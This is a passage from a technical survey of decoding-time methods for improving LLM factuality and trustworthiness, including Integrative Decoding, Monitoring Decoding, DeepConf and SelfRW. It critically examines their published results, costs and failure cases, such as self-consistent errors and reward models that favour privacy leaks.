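One of the published biographies is about the software engineer David Parnas. With greedy decoding, three of the five achievements Qwen2 listed were false, including one about a "causality criterion". The four samples also contained errors, but different ones, and all four mentioned the idea of hiding a program's internal details. Integrative Decoding kept the shared material, and Cheng and colleagues marked all five of its statements as correct.

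The gains on LongFact came mostly from including more facts in each answer. For Gemma 2, precision rose only from 95.7% to 97.1%, while recall rose from 58.3% to 69.7%, or from roughly 75 true facts per answer to 89. The instruction to answer again included the phrase "try to add more details", which the greedy prompt did not, so some of the extra facts may be due to the wording. GPT-4 judged these facts without a reference text, so the precision figures are less reliable than those for Biographies.

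The prompts could also have helped on Biographies, since they warned the model that some of the earlier answer might be wrong. But the prompt was the same for any number of samples, and accuracy kept rising as Cheng and colleagues went from one sample to 16, so combining the samples must have helped too. The gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from four to 16 adds about as much as going from one to four. For TruthfulQA and Biographies, Cheng and colleagues chose the number of samples using labelled validation questions, which counts as calibration in Huang's scheme. Larger models tended to benefit more. On Biographies, Llama 2 gained about one point with 7 billion parameters and 12 points with 70 billion.

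### Cost and rival methods

Other methods also apply agreement to open-ended text, usually by asking the model to compare the samples. Universal self-consistency puts all the samples in one prompt and has the model pick the most consistent one. Self-reflection has the model extract the correct information from the samples and answer again, and fine-grained self-consistency has it merge what the samples share. Self-endorsement splits each sample into facts and checks every fact against the other samples. It then selects the best-supported sample or writes a new answer from the supported facts. The table gives results for Llama 3, with the time per token relative to greedy decoding.

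| Method | Time | TruthfulQA, truthful | LongFact, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 53.4% | 70.7% |
| Universal self-consistency | 9.1 | 56.8% | 71.8% |
| Integrative Decoding | 11.0 | 63.4% | 77.7% |
| Self-reflection | 19.3 | 57.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 19.3 | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| Self-endorsement, rewriting | 71.4 | 54.4% | 47.7% |
| Self-endorsement, selecting | 82.1 | 58.0% | 68.0% |

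Universal self-consistency takes slightly less compute, but Cheng and colleagues found that the model tended to pick whichever sample came first in the prompt. The methods that prompt the model to rewrite an answer lost many true facts on long texts. Integrative Decoding did not always score best. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen2 was truthful 62.9% of the time with the rewriting form of self-endorsement, compared with 60.0% with Integrative Decoding.

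The times are for four samples, while Integrative Decoding used 16 on LongFact. Each additional sample requires generating another full answer and processing another copy at every step, so the computation grows much faster than the benefit.

### A larger model as monitor

A model may repeat the same error with high confidence in every sample. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, respond to this problem by having a larger model from the same family check the answer every three tokens. The check uses the ratio

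$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p^*$ is the larger model's probability for a token and $p$ is the smaller model's. Earlier tokens count for more. If the weighted total is too low, the decoder rewrites the three tokens, trying the smaller model's top two candidates at each position and keeping the two partial answers with the highest scores.

Suppose the smaller model gives Almaty 0.43 and Astana 0.35, while the larger one gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The ratios of the larger model's probability to the smaller's are 0.23 and 2.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the decoder would reject "Almaty" and replace it with "Astana". Contrastive decoding between two models uses the same ratio, but here the ratio affects the text only where the check fails.

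Chang and colleagues used Integrative Decoding with four samples as a baseline. Each cell below lists the scores for greedy decoding, Integrative Decoding and Monitoring Decoding, in that order. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are sets of factual questions with short answers.

| Model (monitor) | TruthfulQA, truthful | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (70B) | 38.2 / 40.9 / 44.1 | 64.8 / 59.3 / 72.1 | 36.6 / 33.1 / 40.5 | 24.2 / 10.9 / 27.5 |
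| Llama 3 8B (70B) | 43.6 / 41.9 / 47.1 | 72.4 / 77.0 / 80.8 | 39.6 / 38.5 / 47.4 | 81.4 / 73.1 / 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B (27B) | 45.5 / 46.5 / 54.7 | 54.0 / 41.7 / 64.6 | 23.0 / 19.0 / 31.0 | 60.9 / 48.3 / 79.9 |

Monitoring Decoding had the best score in all 12 comparisons, and Integrative Decoding did worse than greedy decoding in nine of them. Integrative Decoding may have done worse on GSM8K because samples can solve a problem in different ways, and combining their predictions token by token can mix steps that don't belong together. A vote avoids this because it compares only the final answers.

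The TruthfulQA results are harder to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues. For Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues found a gain of 10 points, while Chang and colleagues found a loss of 1.7. The smaller number of samples may be part of the reason, and the prompts and judge models may also have differed enough to matter. Cheng and colleagues were also testing their own method, which competes with the one Chang and colleagues proposed.

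The success of Monitoring Decoding suggests that a second model can supply knowledge that no amount of agreement within the first can replace. But Chang and colleagues don't give the larger model's own scores. As with Yi in self-evaluation decoding, someone who can run the 70-billion-parameter model might do better to ask it directly. The case for monitoring would then rest on speed. It took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding with the small model, compared with 9.2 times for Integrative Decoding with eight samples. (The throughput reported for Monitoring Decoding implies only about 2.7 times, so one of its two figures must be wrong.)

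Whether outside help works also depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all give the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. On its multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

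The two findings are compatible, because the first figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the other covers only models that were wrong. A second model helps when it can answer the question correctly, but adding more models that can't may lead them to agree on the same plausible wrong answer.

### When every sample repeats a misconception

Suppose a model has learned the common but unsupported claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. In every copy, it gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.7 and "nothing" 0.2. The false answer is therefore 3.5 times as likely as "nothing" in one copy, and combining four copies raises that ratio to about 150. Integrative Decoding gives the same false answer as greedy decoding, but with much stronger apparent support.

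Such self-consistent errors are common. Tan and colleagues found that their number stays about the same or rises as models grow, while errors that vary between samples become rarer. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much samples differ in meaning, on science questions with Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

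Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning made errors more uniform but much rarer. It raised the chance that two wrong answers to a math problem matched from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, it cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%.

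TruthfulQA is a good test of the objection because its questions target misconceptions. Cheng and colleagues found that Integrative Decoding raised truthfulness by 4 to 10 points in all six models, when it should have lowered it if agreement usually reinforced misconceptions. This suggests that the model repeats many misconceptions in some samples and corrects them in others. But these averages don't separate out the questions where every sample was wrong, and Bahuguna's results show that gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

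The published examples also weaken the result. When asked why chameleons change color, Mistral mentioned blending in with their surroundings, which is largely a misconception, under both greedy decoding and Integrative Decoding. All four samples contained the same claim. Yet in the paper, the greedy answer counts as wrong and the Integrative Decoding answer as correct. When asked whether someone can be born of a virgin, three of the four samples attributed the belief that Jesus was to Judaism as well as Christianity. The combined answer repeated the error but counts as correct, apparently because it added that the belief is not a scientific fact.

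In a third, more encouraging example, greedy decoding described voodoo dolls as a way to influence people through spells, while the combined answer added that their power to cause harm is "largely a misconception". Two of the samples had made the same point, so agreement between samples helped produce the correction here.

GPT-4 marked the answers in the main test, so some of the gain could reflect bias in its marking. For another method, *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found that changing the judge turned a gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 3.9 on the same answers. Cheng and colleagues had three students check answers to 128 questions. The students rated 65.6% of the Integrative Decoding answers and 64.1% of the self-reflection answers as truthful, a difference of two answers. They did not check answers from greedy decoding,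 so their ratings can't confirm the gain over the baseline. A more direct test would group the questions by how many samples contained the misconception and compare the two decoding rules within each group.

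## Keeping only the most confident reasoning: DeepConf

Majority voting and Integrative Decoding give every sample equal weight. DeepConf uses the model's token probabilities to measure how confident the model was while writing each sample, discards the least confident samples, and takes a weighted vote among the rest. It can also stop generating a low-confidence sample partway through, which saves computation. DeepConf is designed for models that reason at length before they answer.

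### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced the measure on which DeepConf builds. Self-certainty is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{ij}\big)$$

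where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero for a uniform distribution and rises as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

In the first example about Kazakhstan's capital, only four tokens are possible, with probabilities of 43%, 35%, 16% and 6%. Self-certainty at that position is 0.26. If one city had a probability of 97% and the other three tokens had 1% each, self-certainty would be 2.08, whether that city was Astana or Almaty.

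Kang and colleagues support the measure with a proof about training. A small training step that makes a token more probable raises self-certainty at that position exactly when

$$p > \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability. In the example, the sum is 0.34. Training on another sentence that names Astana (0.35) would therefore raise self-certainty, but so would training on one that names Almaty (0.43). The proof explains why models become more certain of what their training text repeats, which includes repeated errors.

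The table compares self-certainty with two trained reward models on 64 answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The outcome reward model scores a finished answer, and the process reward model scores each step. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs.

| Way of choosing the answer | GSM8K | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 42.9% |
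| Self-certainty | 88.9% | 45.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 89.9% | 39.6% |
| Process reward model | 95.2% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote | 91.0% | 50.4% |

Self-certainty nearly matched the outcome reward model on math and beat it on code. The process reward model, which specializes in mathematics, was much better on GSM8K. But a majority vote beat self-certainty on both tests and needs no probabilities. Self-certainty is more clearly useful where voting is impossible, such as when the answer is a computer program. There it beat greedy decoding with both models Kang and colleagues tried.

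Kang and colleagues also combined self-certainty with voting. In their version of Borda voting, the answer with confidence rank $r$ among $N$ samples gets $(N-r+1)^p$ votes, so a larger $p$ gives more influence to the confident samples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a majority vote and 56.7% for self-certainty alone. The best $p$ depends on the task and the number of samples, and they recommend tuning it on validation questions. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty earlier, to choose each step of the reasoning, and reports matching or beating majority voting in several cases with a similar amount of computation.

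### The weakest part of a trace

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, call a sample's reasoning and answer a trace. They measure confidence at position $i$ from the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i^{(j)}$$

This is self-certainty without the constant, computed over only the top candidate tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. $C_i$ is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have large negative log-probabilities, which the minus sign makes positive. The minus sign can be confusing because the probable token itself adds little to $C_i$.

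Fu and colleagues argue that averaging confidence over the whole trace can hide a serious local problem. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 12 except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where the reasoning goes wrong and confidence falls to 6. The overall average is still 11.4. DeepConf therefore averages over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and the lowest window average in this trace is 6.

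That minimum is called the lowest group confidence. A less extreme measure, here called lowest-tenth confidence, averages the 10% of windows with the lowest confidence. Tail confidence uses only the last 2,048 tokens, on the grounds that reasoning often deteriorates toward the end and the final steps determine the answer.

DeepConf then keeps the top 10% or the top 90% of traces by one of these measures and adds up their confidence for each answer $a$:

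$$V(a) = \sum_{t} C_t\,\mathbf{1}(a_t = a)$$

Here $C_t$ is the confidence of trace $t$ and $a_t$ is its answer. Suppose a model writes five traces for the earlier problem about Grace and Alex, whose combined weight is 623 pounds. Three traces contain the same mistake and end with the answer 627.

| Trace | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 623 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 627 | 12.0 |
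| 4 | 627 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 627 | 11.0 |

A majority vote returns 627, by three votes to two. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because 627 totals 34.5 and 623 only 27.5. If the decoder keeps only the two most confident traces, it returns 623, because both traces end in that answer.

The published results also show that almost all of DeepConf's effect comes from discarding traces. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting over 512 traces averaged 83.0%, and weighting without filtering averaged 83.0% to 83.2%, depending on the confidence measure. Keeping 10% of 512 traces leaves about 51, so an answer that appears in only 26 of the original traces can win if those 26 are among the most confident.

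### Gains and losses on contest problems

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on GPQA Diamond and on four sets of 30 problems from mathematics competitions. The table shows the competition results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 512 traces per problem.

| Percent correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 91.9 | 91.8 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
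| Majority vote | 96.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 97.4 | 99.9 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 96.7 | 97.8 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Lowest-tenth confidence, top 10% | 96.5 | 98.1 | 82.9 | 90.5 |
| Lowest-tenth confidence, top 90% | 96.3 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 92.9 |

DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025. Majority voting alone reached 97.0%, so using confidence added 2.9 points, or less than one of the 30 problems. Each figure is an average over 64 runs, which drew their traces from a fixed pool of 4,096 per problem. Averaging makes the figures less dependent on which traces each run drew, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

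The same setting lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%, a loss of slightly more than one problem. On BRUMO 2025, keeping the top 10% raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.4% with tail confidence but lowered it to 82.9% with lowest-tenth confidence.

Accuracy changed more for smaller models, in both directions. Keeping only the 10% of reasoning traces with the highest tail confidence raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a gain of about four problems, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025, a loss of about two.

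Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces share a wrong answer. If the slip in the weight problem had occurred in traces 1 and 2, the filter would have discarded three correct traces and kept two wrong ones. They recommend keeping the top 90% of traces in such cases. This discards about 51 of 512 traces, so it can change the winning answer only if that answer leads by roughly 51 votes or fewer. Keeping the top 90% by tail confidence brought GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 back to 92.9%.

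The cautious setting, which keeps the top 90%, also loses most of the accuracy gain. Over the 23 combinations, tail confidence averaged 84.5% with the top 10% and 83.3% with the top 90%, compared with 83.0% for majority voting. DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT 2025 fell from 14.3 points to 0.3. The cautious setting can still reduce accuracy, as it did when keeping the top 90% by lowest-tenth confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on BRUMO 2025 to 85.3%.

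DeepConf runs with fixed settings, and Fu and colleagues describe it as needing no tuning. However, the best confidence measure and the best share of traces to keep differ between models and contests. Getting the larger gains without the larger losses would require labelled problems for choosing the measure and share, which Huang counts as calibration.

### Stopping weak traces early

To reach 99.9%, the model had to finish all 512 traces for each problem. A second version of DeepConf saves tokens by stopping some traces before they are finished. For each new question, the model first completes 16 warm-up traces, and the decoder records the lowest group confidence of each. The strict version sets its threshold at a level that only the top 10% of these traces (one or two of them) reach, while the lenient version uses a level that 90% reach.

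The decoder then stops each further trace as soon as its current window average falls below the threshold, because the filter would discard that trace anyway. It stops sampling altogether when one answer holds at least 95% of the vote weight or when there are 512 traces. The threshold comes from the question itself and requires no labelled examples.

On AIME 2025, the strict version with GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 complete traces, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. On HMMT 2025, the strict version generated 76.2% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%. The abstract of *Deep Think with Confidence* (ICLR 2026) reports the 99.9% accuracy and the 84.7% token reduction in one sentence, but no single run achieved both.

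Much of DeepConf's token saving comes from stopping once enough traces agree. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a majority vote over 512 traces took 200 million tokens. Stopping low-confidence traces early reduced this to 140 million, and ending the process at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million, with no change in accuracy. An ordinary majority vote could also stop once its traces agree, so comparing DeepConf with a vote that always runs to 512 traces overstates how much of the saving comes from confidence.

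### Confidence and length

Wrong traces also tend to be long, so a confidence score might work mainly by detecting length. Mallappa (2026) examined this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows how often each score ranked a right trace above a wrong one on the same problem. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
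|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shortest trace first | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| Lowest group confidence, with the effect of length removed | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than guessing. The explanation is partly statistical, because a longer trace has more windows, so its least confident window is likely to score lower even if the reasoning is equally good. Within single long traces on MATH500, the lowest group confidence fell by an average of 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens.

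Early stopping had no advantage over sampling fewer traces either. In a simulation on MATH500 with half the compute of 16 full traces, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were almost equally accurate.

These results don't refute the gains that Fu and colleagues found with much larger models on harder problems. Many of Mallappa's traces were shorter than a single window, so their lowest group confidence was just the average over the trace. The statistical effect also doesn't apply to tail confidence, which covers a fixed number of tokens in any long trace. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which presents a rival method, offers some outside support for tail confidence. The rival method beat majority voting by 5.4% on average but DeepConf's tail version by only 1.7%, so the tail version must also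 have beaten majority voting. However, Fu and colleagues used majority voting as their main baseline and did not check whether keeping the shortest traces would have worked as well.

### Confidence on factual questions

The contest results show that low confidence can reveal reasoning that has gone wrong, provided other traces reach the right answer. But DeepConf, like an ordinary vote, can't correct a misconception that the model repeats confidently in every trace.

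Confidence also doesn't help when the model answers in one token without reasoning first. The probabilities at that position are the same whichever city the decoder samples, so "Almaty" and "Astana" samples get equal scores and the weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote. Traces can differ in confidence only if the model also writes other text that varies between them.

Token probabilities are more useful for comparing different questions. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score based on the first meaningful token of a greedy answer:

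$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the $K$ most probable tokens. With the four cities from the example, the score is 0.14, and with one city at 97% it would be 0.88.

They applied the score to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered factual questions without documents. The score ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one 87.5% of the time on PopQA and 76.4% on TriviaQA. Measuring agreement with ten further samples was slightly less accurate, at 83.9% and 74.8%, and required about eleven times as much text. Asking the models to state their confidence gave about 70% on both.

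A developer could use this score to decide when a model should decline to answer or look the answer up, but not to select "Astana" from a set of samples. Gabriel and Wang don't expect the score to detect false answers that a model gives with high confidence.

Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested DeepConf on questions that require finding facts. Five models searched for documents and made eight attempts at each question in four benchmarks. DeepConf did better than majority voting in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, equally well in six and worse in two. The average gain was 0.9 points. MiniMax-M2.7 had the largest gain, from 40.7% to 46.0% on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) also found only a small difference when it tested models that operate websites, with 43.8% for DeepConf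 and 43.2% for majority voting.

Kook and colleagues attribute the small gains to copying. If a retrieved page names Almaty as the capital, the model can repeat the name with high confidence, whether or not the page is right, because the word is already in its input. With one of the models, tokens that also occurred in the retrieved documents had an average log-probability 0.5 higher than other tokens, so they were typically about 1.6 times as probable. In the median attempt, 93% of the content tokens also occurred in the retrieved documents. As a result, attempts at the same question received similar confidence scores. Even on questions where every attempt was wrong, the average confidence was 87% of its highest level.

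Copying is probably not the whole explanation. When Kook and colleagues excluded the copied tokens, the scores of attempts at the same question spread out again but were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

They instead weighted each attempt by the share of its answer's words that appear in the best-matching retrieved document. With Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, this gave 71.1%, compared with 65.7% for DeepConf and 62.0% for majority voting. The score measures faithfulness to the retrieved document, so an answer copied from an outdated page about Almaty would also score well.

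Refusals are another difficulty. *CoRefine* (2026) reports that filtering DeepConf traces with a simple confidence threshold did not improve accuracy on a version of BixBench where models may decline to answer. Settings tuned by hand for one model also did not work for another.

### Long answers

*IUQ* (2026) reports that measures based on token probabilities become less effective as the text gets longer, which makes long factual answers even harder to score this way. It instead asks the model short questions about each claim and measures the token probabilities of the short replies.

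DeepConf averages confidence over long windows, so a single false detail would barely affect the result. Suppose a biography of the poet Abai gives the wrong year of birth in four tokens, each with a confidence of 6, while every other token in the window has a confidence of 12. The window's average falls by only about 0.01. The average over a much shorter window would fall noticeably, but it would also fall when the model was harmlessly uncertain about how to begin a sentence.

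Self-certainty could rank biographies, which vary too much for a vote. But the open-ended answers Kang and colleagues tested it on were computer programs, which can be run to see if they work.

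## Ranking answers with two pruned copies of the model: SelfRW

DeepConf ranks samples by confidence, but a model can be just as confident when it reveals a home address as when it declines to. SelfRW scores finished replies for trustworthiness by comparing their probabilities under two pruned copies of the model, one more cautious than the original and one less cautious. It discards replies that score well below the best ones, then uses an existing reward model to choose among the rest.

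### When a reward model prefers the leak

In *Reward Yourself*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) developed SelfRW after finding that two leading reward models, SkyWork and URM, could make output less trustworthy. In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B for email addresses from the Enron dataset, a collection of over 600,000 emails from employees of the energy company. The model refused 85% of these requests with greedy decoding. When a reward model chose the best of 50 samples per request, the refusal rate fell to 60% with SkyWork and 55% with URM.

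The reported figures imply that at least one of the 50 samples was a refusal for about 95% of the requests, but SkyWork often scored another reply higher. The refusal rate fell from 67% with 10 samples to 57% with 100, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain a compliant reply that SkyWork scores highly.

In one published example, the prompt contains a database of personal details, and a caller from a pet store asks for the phone number of a customer named Mia. SkyWork gave 2.63 to a reply that included the number and 1.13 to one that declined. Under the standard preference formula, that gap corresponds to an 82% chance that a person would prefer the reply with the number. Li and colleagues attribute the scores to an overemphasis on helpfulness.

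The same reward models did very well on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. Mistral-7B gave safe replies to 33% of them with greedy decoding and to 100% when either reward model was used to choose the reply. Li and colleagues' suggested explanation is that developers train reward models with safety benchmarks in mind, and that these benchmarks largely overlook privacy and bias.

Independent tests support this for bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared how reward models score a stereotyped sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. Its results imply that an 8-billion-parameter SkyWork model preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 64% of pairs on gender and 58% on occupation, but only 43% on race. These preferences nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Across 24 models, those that ranked higher on the standard benchmark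 for reward models tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also found that some reward models prefer stereotyped answers, though the pattern varied between models.

Training on human preferences can have similar effects. In the older models that *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) examined, it increased stereotypical bias by an average of 150% and privacy leakage by 12%, while truthfulness fell by 25%.

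### Scoring a reply with two copies

Li and colleagues make the two copies by pruning, which means switching off some of a model's weights. To choose which weights to switch off, they use about 100 examples of sensitive requests with the desired replies, and a separate set of ordinary instructions. Switching off the weights that matter mainly for following instructions gives the more cautious copy, and switching off those that matter mainly for the desired replies gives the less cautious one. This requires no training, and because the copies are masked versions of the same model, the computer doesn't have to store three full sets of weights.

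SelfRW then gives each token $x_t$ of a finished reply the log-ratio used in contrastive decoding:

$$s_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{cautious}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{less cautious}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Most tokens, such as "it is", are about equally probable in both copies, so SelfRW averages only the $K$ highest and $K$ lowest token scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{2K}\left(\sum_{\text{highest } K} s_t + \sum_{\text{lowest } K} s_t\right)$$

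In the main tests, $K$ was 5% of the reply's length, so about a tenth of the tokens counted. Larger shares made little difference.

Suppose a user again asks for the home address of the clerk at Astana's city hall, and the model's samples include "I can't share that address" and "It is 12 Abai Street". The probabilities below are invented, and each word is one token.

| Token | Cautious copy | Less cautious copy | Log-ratio |
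|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| can't | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| share | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| that | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| address | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | | | |
| It | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −2.77 |
| Abai | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Street | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

With $K = 1$, the refusal scores (3.69 + 0)/2 = 1.84 and the reply with the address scores (0 − 2.77)/2 = −1.39. Averaging over all five tokens would have given 0.92 and −0.83, so using only the extremes almost doubles the gap between the two replies.

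### The filter and the final choice

The SelfRW score doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, so Li and colleagues use it only as a filter. They discard every reply that scores more than 5 points below the third-highest score among the 50 samples, then use SkyWork or URM to choose from the remaining replies. On an ordinary question, the two copies should give similar probabilities to each sample, so the filter should remove few replies.

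In the example about Mia, the refusal had a SelfRW score of 31.5 and the reply with her number had 8.84. If the third-highest score was also 31.5, the cutoff would be 26.5, and the leak would not reach SkyWork. But if only two of the 50 samples were refusals and the rest scored about 9, the cutoff would fall to about 4, so the leaks would pass and SkyWork could choose one.

The filter is therefore reliable only when at least three samples are good refusals. This may be why refusal rates fell, especially for Qwen2.5 and Llama, when Li and colleagues based the cutoff on the fifth- or eighth-highest score. They chose the third-highest score in case SelfRW was overconfident about a reply, but the highest score worked about as well.

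The published scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. An average log-ratio of 31.5 would mean that the selected tokens were typically almost 50 trillion times as probable in the cautious copy as in the other. The software may use a different scale, perhaps a sum instead of an average. The scale affects the cutoff, because the two replies about the clerk differ by only 3.2 points, so a margin of 5 would keep both. Anyone reproducing SelfRW should check the scale first.

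SelfRW computes its score without auxiliary models but uses a trained reward model to choose the final answer, so the claim in *Reward Yourself* that it needs no auxiliary models is true only of the score. With SelfRW, developers don't have to retrain that reward model for privacy and bias. SelfRW also needs labelled examples to build the copies and validation data to decide how much to prune, which Huang would count as calibration.

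### Results on privacy and bias

The four tests use data from *TrustLLM* (2024), a large benchmark of trustworthiness. In the database test, a third party asks for someone's private details, as in the example about Mia. The email test uses the Enron requests. In the stereotype test, the model is asked for its opinion of stereotyped statements, and in the preference test, it is asked to choose between two contestable views or tastes. The score in every test is the percentage of replies in which the model declines. Each cell below gives the results for greedy decoding, SkyWork, and SkyWork with SelfRW, in that order.

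| Model | Database | Email | Stereotypes | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61 / 73 / 84 | 50 / 66 / 85 | 71 / 71 / 89 | 31 / 20 / 51 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79 / 96 / 100 | 31 / 82 / 97 | 69 / 67 / 90 | 10 / 10 / 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 / 67 / 75 | 27 / 39 / 50 | 98 / 97 / 100 | 7 / 8 / 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 / 85 / 89 | 85 / 60 / 88 | 95 / 82 / 99 | 92 / 90 / 100 |

SkyWork alone did worse than greedy decoding in six of the 16 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Adding SelfRW gave the highest refusal rate in all 16. (For Llama on stereotypes with SkyWork, a chart in the paper shows 73% instead of the table's 82%.)

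For Llama on the email test, most of SelfRW's gain came from reversing the drop in refusals that the reward model had caused. The final refusal rate was only three points above that of greedy decoding, and with URM it was the same, at 85%. Someone who cared only about refusals could use greedy decoding with this model and avoid generating 50 samples.

Sampling is worthwhile because reward models improve other answers. On GSM8K math problems, URM raised Mistral's accuracy from 32% to 65%, and accuracy was 66% with SelfRW added. Across four tests of general ability and all four models, SelfRW never changed accuracy by more than one point.

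Qwen2.5 had the weakest result on preferences. The reported figures imply that it declined in at least one of 50 samples for only about 38% of the questions, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored above that. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's poor result on the email test to pruned copies that differed too little in caution.

SelfRW also made better use of its examples than a conventional classifier did. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the same examples and used it as the filter, Llama's refusal rate on the email test rose only from 60% to 65%. Llama Guard, a ready-made safety filter, lowered it to 52%. SelfRW reached 79% with 25 examples and 88% with 100. In the database test with Qwen2.5, filtering by the model's own uncertainty about safety left the refusal rate at 67%, the same as SkyWork's, while SelfRW reached 75%.

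With Vicuna, SelfRW increased the time per sample from 2 to 4 seconds and memory use from 17 to 20 gigabytes. The classifier and Llama Guard also took 4 seconds but needed 35 gigabytes. SelfRW has to mask the model's weights, so customers who use a model through an API can't apply it.

Li and colleagues also used SelfRW to choose training data. They used SkyWork to select replies to 1,000 ordinary instructions and 200 privacy and stereotype prompts, with and without the filter, and fine-tuned Mistral and Vicuna on the results. Mistral's refusal rate on the database test was 61% before fine-tuning, 63% after training on replies selected without the filter, and 81% after training on those selected with it. Vicuna's rates were 79%, 95% and 100%, respectively. The fine-tuned models used greedy decoding, so they didn't need 50 samples per question, but this use of the method requires updating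 the language model itself.

### Refusal as a measure of trustworthiness

A reply that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily leak anything, so *TrustLLM* counts correct disclosures separately from refusals. With one email prompt, ChatGPT never refused but also never gave a correct address, so any address it gave was a hallucination. When the same prompt included five other people's addresses as examples, it refused 6% of the time and gave the correct address 60% of the time. The refusal rates are almost the same, but only the second case is a serious leak. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) also reports leakage and refusals as separate measures on the Enron data.

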